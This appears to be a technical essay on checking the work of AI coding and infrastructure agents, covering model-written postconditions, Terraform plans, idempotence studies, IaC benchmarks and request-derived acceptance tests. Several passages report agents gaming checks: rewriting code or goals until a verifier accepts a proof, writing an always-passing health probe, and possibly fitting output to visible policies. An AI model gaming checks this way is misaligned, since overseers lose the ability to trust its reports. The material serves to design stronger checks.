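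Endres and colleagues then tested model-written postconditions on 525 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it held for the repaired function and failed for the faulty one when the project's tests ran. Across all models and prompts, the postconditions caught 64 bugs, about one in eight. GPT-4 with its better prompt caught 47. One of these bugs was in a library that wraps help text. The documentation gave a maximum line width, and GPT-4 wrote an assertion that no line exceeds it. The assertion failed because the code made every line after the first too long.

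One in eight is a generous count, because it pools 40 attempts at each function and the tests already included inputs that triggered the bugs, so a postcondition only had to notice a wrong result. Even in the best setting, only 39% of GPT-4's individual postconditions compiled and held for the repaired code. The older approach infers postconditions from a program's observed behaviour, so when the code is faulty, they usually include the fault. This approach did far worse. Daikon, a tool that uses it, produced a postcondition that separated faulty from repaired code for only three of 101 bugs, and two of those three were wrong.

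Later work suggests that calling these postconditions "correct" was also a little optimistic. For *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri reused the most discriminating of GPT-4's postconditions for each of 155 problems and had a newer model write fresh inputs. On six problems the good solution violated the postcondition, though the problem description may have excluded some of those inputs.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write complete logical contracts in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. For each task, the agent wrote a precondition that should accept exactly the valid inputs and a postcondition that should accept exactly the correct outputs. It had 75 minutes, a budget of $2.50 and three sample cases.

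The hidden tests averaged well over 200 per problem and included "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's solutions. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to run the contracts on these tests, and a contract failed if it gave a single wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models succeeded on between 21.5% and 25.5%, largely because their contracts often failed to compile.

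The 77% from 2023 and the 77.8% from 2026 measure different things, because GPT-4 could earn credit for one true statement about a function, whereas Gemini had to describe the function completely.

Agents were better at writing specifications that accept right answers than ones that also reject wrong answers. GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 77% of problems when the tests contained only valid inputs and right outputs, and on 58% when they also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Being able to write the program didn't guarantee a correct specification. Agarwal and colleagues could check 187 of the problems this model specified wrongly against its ordinary coding results, and it had solved 153 of them in Python.

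Some contracts omitted an assumption about the input, as a log check would if it didn't account for an existing `app.log.gz`. Others accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. On one problem, Gemini wrote an elaborate postcondition that rejected valid answers, while Opus wrote a simpler one that was correct. Competition problems are logically harder than the log request, but their authors state them far more carefully than most users state their requests, so the scores don't show whether models would do better or worse on users' requests. Still, the scores make it unwise to use a generated postcondition before trying it on some results known to be right and some known to be wrong.

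### Leaving the postcondition in ordinary language

A postcondition can also stay in English, with a model deciding whether the code meets it. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) does this for whole software systems. The tool first writes a precondition and a postcondition in English for each function. Starting from the precondition, a model then goes through the function block by block, working out what must be true after each block from what was true before it. If what it has inferred at a return statement doesn't guarantee the postcondition, the tool flags a possible bug. Where the wording is precise enough to become a formula, the tool can pass that step to an automatic solver.

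Applied to script B, this procedure would infer that the five logs no longer exist anywhere after `find ... -delete`, and compare that with the postcondition "each old log survives as a compressed copy". It could do this before the script ran, but it would depend on the model correctly predicting how the tools behave in detail, including how `find` counts days.

The source of a specification matters as much as the reasoning based on it. Ding and colleagues show this with a C compiler that Anthropic produced with Claude Code. One function recognises the reserved words of C, but it rejects any word whose first letter is not on a list of 16, so it wrongly rejects `nullptr`. When Claude Code wrote a specification from the function itself, it included the mistake as a requirement. A specification based on how the rest of the compiler uses the function did not include it. For a one-off script,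 the equivalent is to derive the postcondition from the user's request and not from the script.

FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in systems of 11,000 to 143,000 lines that their developers had already tested, taking no more than two days per system. It tries up to ten times to trigger a suspected bug with a test case, and reports the bug only if it succeeds. Each reported bug therefore has evidence from an actual run, but there is no comparable evidence when the tool reports nothing. We also can't tell from the number of bugs found how many it missed.

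*Neuro-Formal Verification* measures how reliable a model's unaided judgment is. Lahiri took 103 correct Python functions and 103 faulty ones, with a postcondition for each, and asked a model whether each function satisfied its postcondition. The model answered every time and was wrong in 58 of the 206 cases, rejecting 56 correct functions and accepting two faulty ones. A model this strict could serve as an inexpensive filter if somebody checked its rejections, but dealing with so many false alarms would be exhausting. Models can also be too lenient when they judge specifications. In the Verus study, GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own faulty contracts and approved 49.

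In Lahiri's alternative, a model translates the function and the postcondition into Dafny, and the system accepts only verdicts that Dafny's verifier can prove. The model must write down what the library functions do and what inputs are allowed before it sees the postcondition, and may not change those parts later. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 cases and abstained on the rest. Of the 128 verdicts, 118 were correct, or 92%.

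Without those restrictions, a model working with the same verifier proved 98% of the correct functions and also 98% of the faulty ones. It usually rewrote the code or restated the goal until the verifier accepted a proof. The method also needs a strong model. GPT-5 mini "proved" 38 faulty functions, compared with five for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ten of the eleven wrong verdicts that Lahiri examined depended on a precondition. One function computes a power of two modulo $p$, but its description omits the requirement that $p$ be positive. The system rejected the function using $p = -1$, a real counterexample to the postcondition that the author had presumably never considered. Translating a request into formal logic doesn't make up for the assumptions it leaves unstated.

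Neither system has been evaluated on scripts whose only effect is to change files. For the log request, it makes more sense to have a model read the script before it runs, because a warning then may save the logs and a false alarm only requires a second look. After the run, the Python program can compare the bytes directly.

### Requests that resist a postcondition

Some requests, such as "tidy up the log directory", describe no end state that a program could recognise. The agent can at least require that, for every file present before the run, some file afterwards holds the same contents, compressed or not. A script that does nothing would pass this check, so it also needs a condition that only the user can supply, such as every log being in a folder for its month. The user still has to judge from a listing whether the result looks tidy.

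No single state of the database can show whether the agent made a query faster, so the postcondition for "Make the report query faster" has to compare timings of the old and new queries. It could require that the new query return the same rows and that its median time over 20 runs be at most half the old query's, with the user choosing the factor. Caching can make this check pass falsely, because the first runs may load the data into memory and speed up any later query, even an unchanged one. Alternating between the old and new queries avoids this.

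Other requests are for an explanation, such as "find out why the disk is full". A program can check the sizes in the agent's answer against the output of `du`, the standard disk-usage command, and confirm that the directories the agent names account for most of the used space. It can't confirm the cause the agent gives, such as a forgotten debugging option.

A request like "Keep the logs from filling the disk" is never finished. Lahiri raises a similar difficulty in *Intent Formalization* by asking what a postcondition would mean for an asynchronous event handler, which is code that responds to events as they arrive. A check when the agent finishes its work can confirm that a scheduled job exists and that a trial run frees space on a copy of the directory. After that, a monitor has to measure the free space every day and raise an alarm when it runs low.

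In all these cases, the agent should report what the check covered and what it left out. For the tidying job, that could be "no contents lost, every log in a monthly folder, layout not reviewed".

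## Describing the wanted end state instead of the steps

Many system administrators declare the state a system should end up in, called its desired state, instead of writing a script and checking a postcondition after it runs. A tool compares the declaration with the real system, lists the differences and changes the system to match. Administrators usually keep these declarations in text files under version control, a practice called infrastructure as code.

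A declaration lists resources and the properties each one should have. A resource is anything the tool can look up and change, such as a file, a software package or a rented disk. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts declarations with cloud programming libraries, where the programmer decides the order of the steps.

### From a declaration to a plan

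Terraform is the most popular of these tools for cloud systems. Suppose the log directory sits on a rented disk of 100 GB, and the user asks an agent to enlarge it to 200 GB. The agent changes one number in the declaration:

```
resource "aws_ebs_volume" "logs" {
  availability_zone = "eu-west-1a"
  type              = "gp3"
  size              = 200
}
```

The command `terraform plan` reads the disk's current properties from the cloud provider, compares them with the file, and prints what it would do (shortened here):

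```
  # aws_ebs_volume.logs will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_ebs_volume" "logs" {
      ~ size = 100 -> 200
    }

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Nothing has changed on the disk yet. `terraform apply` makes the changes, and if the user saved the plan to a file, it makes exactly the ones in that file.

The preview matters because small edits can have large effects. If the agent had also changed `eu-west-1a` to `eu-west-1b`, someone reading only the edited file would have seen a one-letter change. The plan would have shown that the disk "must be replaced" and ended with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". A disk can't move between Amazon's zones, so Terraform would delete it with all the logs on it and create an empty one.

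A program can read the plan too. This one accepts the saved plan only if it does what the user asked and touches nothing else that Terraform manages:

```python
import json, subprocess

plan = json.loads(subprocess.check_output(
    ["terraform", "show", "-json", "tfplan"]))
changes = [c for c in plan["resource_changes"]
           if c["change"]["actions"] != ["no-op"]]

assert [c["address"] for c in changes] == ["aws_ebs_volume.logs"]
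change = changes[0]["change"]
assert change["actions"] == ["update"]            # not delete and create
changed = {k for k, v in change["after"].items()
           if v != change["before"].get(k)}
assert changed == {"size"}
assert change["after"]["size"] == 200
```

The assertions amount to a postcondition and a frame condition, and they are tested before anything happens. The log check in the previous section could reject script B only after the logs were gone. An empty plan fails the assertions, so an agent that edited nothing would fail too.

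A good plan can still fail when Terraform applies it. In *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, Qiu, Kon and colleagues trace many such failures to cloud provider requirements that Terraform doesn't know about.

### Tools that keep comparing

Terraform compares the declaration with reality only when someone runs it. Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across many machines, does so continuously. A user might declare that three copies of a web server should be running. A program called a controller counts the copies and starts or stops some until there are three, which is called reconciliation. If a machine fails and takes one copy with it, the controller starts another. `kubectl diff` previews the effect of a new declaration and `kubectl apply` submits it. `kubectl apply` exits with zero once Kubernetes has stored the declaration, which can be well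 before any copy is running, so an agent has to run `kubectl rollout status` to check whether the servers started.

Puppet and Ansible configure individual machines. Puppet reapplies its declaration, called a manifest, every 30 minutes by default, while Ansible acts only when someone runs it. Both can show planned changes without making them, Puppet with `--noop` and Ansible with `--check`. These previews are weaker than Terraform's. Ansible's check mode skips most shell commands, and a step can report an error only because an earlier step it depends on didn't really happen.

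The tools also differ in how they treat drift, which is a departure from the desired state after the tool has finished. For example, an administrator might edit a configuration file by hand. Puppet overwrites the edit within half an hour, while Terraform shows the difference in the next plan and lets a person decide what to do about it.

### Convergence and the second run

Mark Burgess built CFEngine, one of the first tools of this kind, in the 1990s, around an idea he called convergence. Treat one run of the tool as a function $f$ from system states to system states, and let $s^*$ be the desired state. The tool converges if

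$$\forall s\ \exists n:\ f^n(s) = s^* \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(s^*) = s^*,$$

so repeated runs reach the desired state from any starting point and then leave it alone. Idempotence is a different property, $f(f(s)) = f(s)$ for every $s$, which means that a second run changes nothing further. Neither implies the other. A tool that needs two runs to reach $s^*$ converges but isn't idempotent, and one that always stops in the same wrong state is idempotent but doesn't converge.

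Idempotence is easy to test, because anyone can run a script twice without knowing what it was for. The test would catch a script that adds a line to a configuration file with `>>`, because the second run adds the line again. But the three log scripts from the first section would all pass, including the one that does nothing and the one that deletes the logs.

A second run is a more informative test with a declarative tool, because it compares every declared property with the real one. `terraform plan -detailed-exitcode` exits with 0 if there is nothing to change, 2 if there is something, and 1 on an error, so an agent can run it straight after `apply` and check the exit status. The weakness is that the same program makes the changes and checks them. According to a paper on the programme of SPLASH 2026, a programming languages conference, researchers have mostly tested declarations and paid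 little attention to the engines that carry them out.

Declarations in real use often fail the second-run test. In *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code*, Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues (2013) tested 298 versions of 161 public script packages for Chef, a tool similar to Puppet. They ran 3,671 test cases in disposable containers and recorded the system's state before and after each step. They counted a step as idempotent if, once it had succeeded, every later run also succeeded and either left the state unchanged or moved it closer to its target.

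Of the 298 packages, 92 contained at least one step that failed this test. Of the 263 failing steps, 90 were embedded scripts, which are idempotent only if their author makes them so. The sample favoured packages with many embedded scripts, so the share of packages with a failing step was probably lower among all Chef packages of the time.

One of the bugs shows why running a script twice isn't always enough to test it. The package for the Tomcat web server had 25 steps. Step 16 copied some files as the user `tomcat`, unless a certain configuration file already existed. Step 21 rewrote one of the copied files as the administrator, and step 23 created the configuration file. After a complete run, a second run skipped step 16 and succeeded. But if the first run stopped after step 21 or 22, the second run tried step 16 again and failed, because `tomcat` could no longer write to the file. Only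 two of the 23 test cases for this package exposed the problem, and both interrupted the first run at those points.

In another case, a package for the MongoDB database tried to create a directory belonging to a user account that didn't exist. Chef wrongly reported success on the first run and reported the error only on the second. Hummer and colleagues filed this as a bug in Chef itself, and its developers confirmed it.

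Testing covers only the starting states that somebody tries. *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) translates Puppet manifests into a small language of file operations and uses an automatic solver to reason about every starting state at once. To test a manifest $e$ for idempotence, the solver looks for a starting state from which running $e$ twice gives a different result from running it once. This test is meaningful only if $e$ always gives the same result from the same starting state, and Puppet may apply resources in any order that the manifest doesn't rule out. Rehearsal therefore first checks that the order doesn't affect the result.

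Six of 13 real manifests gave different results depending on the order in which Puppet applied their resources. Most of the six left out a dependency, for example by writing a program's configuration file without requiring that Puppet install the program first. One of the six bugs was new. The order check took under two seconds per manifest, and the idempotence check took under one. An earlier prototype that actually installed the software in different orders needed several hours for fewer than ten resources.

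A manifest can also declare a state that can't exist. In an example from Shambaugh and colleagues, one line requires the Perl language to be absent and another requires the Go compiler to be present, but on the version of Linux they used, Go needs Perl. If both are installed, Puppet removes Perl, which also removes Go. The next run installs Go, which brings back Perl. The system alternates forever between two wrong states, though each run on its own looks like ordinary progress.

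Rehearsal's proofs depend on its model of the system. It can't handle manifests with embedded shell scripts, and it misses files that a package creates through its own installation script.

### What the comparison leaves out

An empty plan shows that the declared resources have their declared properties, as far as the tool can read them.

A Terraform plan gives no information about resources that nobody declared. If an agent creates a second disk from the command line, the disk won't appear in any plan, and finding it requires comparing the whole system before and after the run. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, describe a related problem in which each run accounts only for its own changes and not for those others are making at the same time. In their example, one agent is trying to delete a virtual machine for good while another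 is trying to replace it. If the second agent deletes the machine first, the first agent's attempt fails because the machine is gone. The first agent then keeps retrying until it deletes the replacement.

Removing a resource from the configuration file has different effects in different tools. Terraform keeps a record of what it created and plans to delete anything no longer declared. Puppet and Ansible stop managing the resource and leave it in place.

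Some requests, such as emailing all customers, are for an action that leaves no state to compare unless somebody records it. The usual solution is a guard, a condition the tool checks to decide whether a step is still needed. A Chef example in Hummer and colleagues' paper compiles the PHP language from source unless the command `which php` finds it already installed. This guard accepts any version, so if the declared version changes, the tool will skip the step and report no error. Database migration tools similarly store the number of the last migration, which proves that the migration ran but not that it put the right data in the right columns.

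A system can match its declaration and still not work. After Terraform enlarges the log disk from 100 GB to 200 GB, its plan lists no further changes and Amazon reports 200 GB. But the file system still fills only the first 100 GB until somebody extends it, so the application runs out of space when it would have before. The check that matters to the user is the free space that `df` reports on the server.

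### The log request as a standing rule

Turning the log request into a desired state changes what it asks for. An agent could write it for Ansible as a nightly job:

```yaml
- name: Compress old logs every night
  ansible.builtin.cron:
    name: compress-old-logs
    hour: "3"
    minute: "0"
    job: find /srv/app/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mmin +43200 -exec gzip {} +
```

The original request covered the five files that were older than 30 days when the user asked. The rule covers every log as it passes that limit, starting with the one that is 29.5 days old. If the user was clearing space before a backup and wanted the other three logs to stay readable, the rule will compress files it should leave alone. It also recompresses files that people have deliberately unpacked, because `gunzip` restores a file's original modification time. An administrator who unpacks the 400-day-old log to search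 it will find it compressed again the next morning.

The check also has to change, because a log may pass the 30-day limit just after the 3 a.m. run and wait almost a day for the next one. A monitor that raises an alarm at 30 days will give false alarms, so it should wait until 31. For a single run, the agent could make sure once that no `app.log.gz` existed yet, but now this has to be true every night.

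A second run of Ansible will report no changes, but this confirms only that the job is scheduled. Declaring the result itself is harder, because deleting the old logs would also satisfy "no log older than 30 days exists uncompressed". Puppet even has a built-in resource type, `tidy`, that deletes files past a given age. A desired state doesn't specify what the files used to contain, so the job itself has to compare the bytes.

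If the user meant the request to apply once, the agent should run a script and leave no rule behind. "Compress the logs older than 30 days" could mean a single run or a standing rule, so the agent should also settle which one the user meant before acting.

### How well language models write declarations

*IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 458 human-written requests for cloud systems, which a model must turn into Terraform code. GPT-4 succeeded on 19.36% at the first attempt, compared with 86.6% on a benchmark of short Python functions.

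Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, repaired and updated 186 of these tasks. An answer passes if Terraform accepts the file as valid, Terraform can produce a plan from it, and the result satisfies a policy, a set of machine-checkable rules that express the request. GPT-5.4 passed 62.4% of tasks at the first attempt and GPT-4o passed 41.4%. Of GPT-5.4's 70 failures, 28 were invalid files, 14 were valid files that produced no plan, and 28 produced a plan but violated the policy, so checking validity alone would have missed 42 of them.

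GPT-4o reached 84.4% when it had tools for reading the documentation and up to three retries after error messages. The retries repaired most invalid files, but policy failures rose from 9 to 14 because some of the repaired files could now be checked against the policies and failed. When Jouini showed GPT-4o the text of the policies, 79% of those failures disappeared. He concludes that the requests had left out things the policies required. That seems right for many of them, but GPT-4o may also have written its files to fit the checks it could see, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

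That benchmark never deploys anything. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) tested deployment in 153 scenarios for CloudFormation, Amazon's declaration language. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 wrote declarations that deployed at the first attempt in 30.2% and 26.8% of cases, respectively. Repeated feedback raised deployment success considerably, but the match with what the user wanted was only 25.2%, and 8.4% passed the security check.

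*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far of whether the deployed system does what the request said. It has 136 tasks in which an agent must get an application running with Docker or Kubernetes. The agent gets a ticket in ordinary language, a list of requirements that a customer could observe, and a sandbox to try things in. When it submits, the grader keeps only the declaration files, destroys the sandbox and rebuilds everything on a clean system, so anything the agent started by hand is lost.

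The rebuilt system then goes through four layers of checks:

- **Build:** the declared images build.
- **Readiness:** the services start and stay ready for a set period.
- **Behaviour:** requests get right answers, and alarms go off when the grader causes a fault and stay silent when it doesn't.
- **Conformance:** the system has, for instance, the declared number of copies and no passwords in plain text.

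Seven models, most of them mid-sized, tried each task once. They resolved between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks, with Gemini 3.6 Flash first and Claude Sonnet 5 close behind at 72.8%. The largest group of failures, 110 of 313, occurred at readiness, where the software had built but the services didn't start or stay up. On average, models scored 30.7 percentage points higher at repairing a broken configuration than at writing one from scratch, although the two skills were tested on different tasks.

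Ding and colleagues also tried to pass the tasks without doing the work. Submitting the files unchanged solved none of them, and neither did mechanically copying the requirements into a configuration. Another attempt used a health check that always succeeds. This passes the readiness layer, because Kubernetes decides whether a container is ready by running a probe that the agent may have written. The later layers caught it, because the service still had to answer real requests. An agent that writes both a service and its health check is in effect grading itself, so "ready" should count as evidence only if someone else wrote the probe.

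### Editing a declaration or running commands

When an agent runs commands, its reviewer gets a transcript afterwards, and to approve the commands in advance, the reviewer has to predict what each will do on that system. When the agent instead edits a declaration of the wanted end state, the reviewer can approve a short text edit and a computed list of its effects before anything happens. The edit also stays in version control, so someone can later see, for example, when a disk was enlarged and who asked for it.

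Describing the end state isn't always easier for the agent. Yang and colleagues built four simple agents on GPT-4-era models and had them manage virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud.

| Agent works through | Creating | Updating | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Terraform | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| Python library | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Web pages | 33% | 67% | 100% |

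Each column covers only three to five tasks, so the numbers are rough. The Terraform agent did badly at updates partly because its record of the existing system didn't fit into the model's context, a limit that has since grown a great deal. It did best on one update, changing a machine to a cheaper type, which required deleting the machine and creating another. The other agents had to save an image of the machine first and failed at that step, while the Terraform agent changed one attribute. This convenience is also dangerous, as with the disk earlier, because a one-word edit deletes a machine and a reviewer will notice only by reading the plan.

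Declarations also make changes easier to undo. If an agent has changed twenty settings by command, somebody has to find the old values, but with a declaration they can restore the previous version of the file and apply it again. This restores properties but not data, so a replaced disk comes back empty. Amazon also lets users enlarge a disk but not shrink it, so reverting the edit can't turn the 200 GB disk back into a 100 GB one. For resources that hold data, Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes it reject any plan that would delete them. But an agent that can edit the file can also remove the setting, so a check on the plan is a better safeguard.

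An agent that can both run commands on a live system and edit its declaration may fix a fault by command and forget to update the declaration. The service then works until the next `apply` restores the fault. Rebuilding from the files alone, as Ding and colleagues do, reveals the missing change. *DeployBench* (2026) has agents set up research software by running commands on a fresh machine, then checks the final state of that same machine, so a fix that exists nowhere else can still pass. Where a system has declarations, an operator can avoid the problem by giving the agent read-only access to the live system and allowing changes only through reviewed files.

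## Deriving acceptance tests from the request

A declaration only works for things a tool can look up and compare. For most other jobs, the agent can write an acceptance test, a trial on known input, before any script exists, so the test can't copy the script's mistakes. The agent has only the request to work from, so it soon finds gaps in the request when it can't tell what result a test should expect. For example, if a directory already holds both `app.log` and `app.log.gz`, the agent can't write down the right result until the user has said what should happen to them.

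### From the request to four tests

The author lists the requirements, decides what evidence of each one the finished run will leave, and writes one test per requirement. If a requirement will leave no evidence, the author says so next to the tests. The log request, with the answers the user has already given, works out like this:

| Requirement | Evidence after the run | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The old logs survive in compressed form | the `.gz` files, and the original bytes | each copy unpacks to the original |
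| The originals are gone | the list of files | no old log is at its old path |
| Younger logs stay as they were | their bytes before and after | the bytes are the same |
| Age means modification time | a log with an old date in its name, modified yesterday | it is still uncompressed |
| No original disappears before its copy is complete | none | not checked |

The tests run in a disposable container, an isolated copy of a small system that the agent can throw away afterwards.

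```python
import gzip, os, subprocess, time
from pathlib import Path
import pytest

ROOT = Path("/srv/app/logs")              # inside the container
AGES = {"a.log": 2, "b.log": 12, "c.log": 29.5, "d.log": 30.5,
        "e.log": 31.5, "f.log": 45, "g.log": 90, "h.log": 400,
        "sub/i.log": 60,                  # in a subfolder
        "2020-01-01.log": 1}              # old name, modified yesterday
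OLD = ["d.log", "e.log", "f.log", "g.log", "h.log", "sub/i.log"]

@pytest.fixture(scope="module")
def original():
    ROOT.mkdir(parents=True)              # stops if the directory exists
    contents = {}
    for name, days in AGES.items():
        path = ROOT / name
        path.parent.mkdir(exist_ok=True)
        path.write_text(f"{name}\n" * 1000)
        when = time.time() - days * 86400
        os.utime(path, (when, when))
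        contents[name] = path.read_bytes()
    subprocess.run(["sh", "/tmp/script.sh"], timeout=600)
    return contents

def test_old_logs_survive_compressed(original):
    for name in OLD:
        copy = (ROOT / f"{name}.gz").read_bytes()
        assert gzip.decompress(copy) == original[name]

def test_originals_are_gone(original):
    for name in OLD:
        assert not (ROOT / name).exists()

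def test_younger_logs_are_unchanged(original):
    for name in ["a.log", "b.log", "c.log"]:
        assert (ROOT / name).read_bytes() == original[name]

def test_age_is_modification_time(original):
    name = "2020-01-01.log"
    assert (ROOT / name).read_bytes() == original[name]
```

The author writes out the list `OLD` by hand because a test that computed which logs were old from their ages could repeat an arithmetic mistake in the script. The `mkdir` line stops the tests if the directory already exists, so nobody can run them on the real server by accident.

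Script C passes all four tests. Script B, which deletes the old logs, fails only the test for compressed copies. Script A does nothing, so it fails the first two tests but passes the other two, which are prohibitions. A script must therefore pass all four tests to be accepted, because a score of "two of four" would give script A credit for doing nothing.

The ages of the test logs matter as much as the assertions. The faulty `find -mtime +30` skips the 30.5-day-old log, but the fault would not show if every log past the 30-day cutoff were at least 45 days old.

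The requirement in the last row concerns the middle of the run, so the final state doesn't show whether it was met. A separate trial could supply evidence by nearly filling the container's disk, running the script, and checking that every log still exists in either form. Like the earlier run-time check, the four tests don't cover anything outside the log directory.

### What the list of rules contributes

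*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measures how much it helps to give the test writer a list of rules. The study used short tickets for small Python functions, and each ticket left out some edge cases. For example, models that wrote `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, which limits a number to a range, did not handle a lower bound above the upper one.

A code model wrote each function from the ticket alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code, and the failing tests guided a repair. Finally, Haeri and Ghelichi checked the repaired function with a hidden test suite they had written by hand.

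The tester received one of two prompts. The baseline prompt contained the ticket and told the tester to include invalid inputs and edge cases. The other contained the ticket and the function's rules (about five) and asked for one test per rule. For `clamp`, one rule is that the function must raise an error if `lo` is greater than `hi`. The tester and the number of tests were the same in both conditions.

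After repair, every function was correct with the rule list, compared with 62% with the baseline prompt, even though the baseline got up to two rounds of repair and the rule list only one. The gain of 38 percentage points was the same for code written by each of three Claude models. On four tasks held back for a second trial, the rule list scored 61% and the baseline 25%.

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, they counted how many of 30 buggy functions each kind of tester caught.

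| What the tester received | Bugs caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Ticket only | 0 |
| Ticket only, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Ticket, and an instruction to split the task into behaviours first | 2 |
| Ticket, and an instruction to cover edge cases | 18 |
| Ticket, and the rules as one paragraph | 27 |
| Ticket, and the rules as a list, one test each | 30 |

Most of the benefit came from the content of the rules. Planning without them caught 2 bugs, while an unstructured paragraph containing them caught 27. The list caught the last 3, all in a function that splits a sum of money. In those cases, the tester had read the relevant rule but hadn't written a test that triggered the bug.

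Even a list of requirements doesn't guarantee a useful test input. For a function that splits a list into chunks, the tester checked the rule "size must be at least 1" with size 0. The faulty code raised an error for 0 but mishandled -1, so the test missed the bug.

The rules also reduced false alarms. On three functions with trickier behaviour, tests written from the rules never rejected correct code, while the baseline's false-alarm rate was 33%. That figure depends on a single input to a function that turns a number into a spreadsheet column name. In all three attempts, the baseline tests expected 0 to cause an error, but the reference returns an empty string. The comparison with Python's standard library is more convincing because Haeri and Ghelichi didn't write the oracle. For eight functions judged against the real library, the false-alarm rate was 68% for the baseline and 0% with the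 rules.

False alarms do extra harm when a model repairs code to satisfy the tests. In another task, the right output for 3,600 seconds was "1h", but the baseline tester expected "1h 0m 0s", and the repair changed the code towards that wrong answer.

The 38-point gain needs careful interpretation because the tasks are small functions, and Haeri and Ghelichi wrote the tickets, rules and hidden tests for the main experiment themselves. Part of the gain also comes from extra information, since only the tester saw the rules while the code model worked from the bare ticket. If a ticket doesn't specify what `clamp` should do when the lower bound exceeds the upper, the code model can't tell whether to raise an error or swap the bounds. The rule list specifies this, and the hidden tests check it.

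Haeri and Ghelichi reply that the baseline tester also knew to try edge cases. They add that the hidden tests go beyond the rules, since the rule-based tests caught only 9 of 12 bugs on the held-back tasks. The missed bugs show that the rules and the hidden tests differ, but the baseline tester still had to guess answers that the rule-based tester could read in the rules. The experiment also never gave the code model the rules from the start, as a sensible user would after writing them down.

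The size of the gap also varies. When Haeri and Ghelichi used a different service to generate tests for the same 30 buggy functions, Sonnet 4.6's tests caught every bug without the rules, compared with 18 in the main experiment. Claude Opus 4.8's tests caught half the bugs without the rules and all of them with the rules. On 24 public programming problems with thorough descriptions, the rules didn't help. Tests written with them caught 13 of 22 bugs, and the baseline tests caught 14. The rules help when a request leaves something out, as most users' requests do.

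### Where the rules come from

An agent can try to derive the rules from the request, but it can't recover what the request omits. When Haeri and Ghelichi asked Sonnet 4.6 to list the rules from the ticket alone, the list mostly restated the ticket, and tests based on it caught 47% of the bugs and raised no false alarms. When they asked it to prioritise errors and boundary conditions, tests based on its rules caught every bug, but the false-alarm rate rose to 33% because the model had invented some of the rules. For instance, it decided that a Roman numeral parser should reject lower-case "iv".

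So an agent is good at finding edge cases but less good at deciding what should happen in them. For the logs, it could draft the row about `app.log.gz` and leave the expected result for the user to fill in.

Documentation is another source of rules. In *LLM2Alloy* (Rashid and Malik, 2026), GPT-4o translated a library's README into Alloy, a formal language for describing sets of things and the relations between them. GPT-4o then wrote tests from the Alloy model in a fresh session.

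One of the two libraries was Flipper, which lets developers switch features of their software on and off. According to its README, each switch has a unique name. The Alloy model expressed uniqueness as a predicate, a statement that may be true or false and therefore needs checking. The resulting test created two switches with the same name and expected an error, but Flipper accepted both, which the library's own tests had missed.

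The pipeline found the bug in all three runs. GPT-4o, working straight from the README, wrote 37 tests in each of three runs, and all of them passed. They exercised 68% of the code's branches, but none tried a duplicate name. Branch coverage can't expose this kind of bug, because the branch that should reject a duplicate doesn't exist.

Rashid and Malik also generated an Alloy model from Flipper's source code. This model encoded uniqueness as a fact, which Alloy assumes always holds, so no test checked it. The two models differed on uniqueness, which pointed to the bug.

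This was a small study of two libraries using one older model. It found no bug in the second library, and Flipper's developers haven't yet confirmed the one it found in the first. It's also unclear whether the formal language was necessary. The direct approach had access to the uniqueness rule in the README but skipped it. A plain numbered list with one test per item might have worked as well, but Rashid and Malik didn't try one.

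### Matching each test to the evidence

A test of a function reads its return value. An agent's run may leave files, database records and a transcript, so the author of a test has to know which of these the test can read.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a program to check an agent's task before any attempt exists. The system is given only the task statement and the initial state, without a reference solution or the official tests. An ordinary coding agent writes the program, with three additions to its instructions.

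The evidence header lists everything the check will be able to read. For a customer-service task, that is the conversation and the database before and after it. Every test must rely on something in the list. If nothing there can show whether a requirement holds, the agent must leave it unchecked rather than make up a criterion. If the recorded state and the agent's own account both bear on a requirement, the test goes by the state, because the account is easier to fake.

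In one banking task, the bank's agent must verify a customer's identity before helping her. Zhang and colleagues took a good run and removed the call that records the verification. Veritas's check rejected the altered run because it required the database record. The same coding agent without the additions had written a check that passed the run, because it also accepted a conversation in which the bank's agent asked for identity details and the customer supplied them.

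Some requirements come from domain rules that the task statement doesn't mention. Veritas gives the agent a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, and tells it to use only those that apply. Veritas uses the library only when the check can read the transcript. In one airline task, a customer wanted to use all her free baggage allowance. Without the library, Claude Code concluded from past bookings that she had none. With the library, it found a rule linking the allowance to membership level and correctly expected one bag.

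Nine short rules for writing tests apply to every task. Among other things, they require tests to judge results rather than the method, fail any attempt that does nothing, and use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. They also require the agent to deliver a file that loads.

After the agent finishes, a short program tests the check. If the check crashes, or accepts a result known to be wrong, such as the untouched initial state, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

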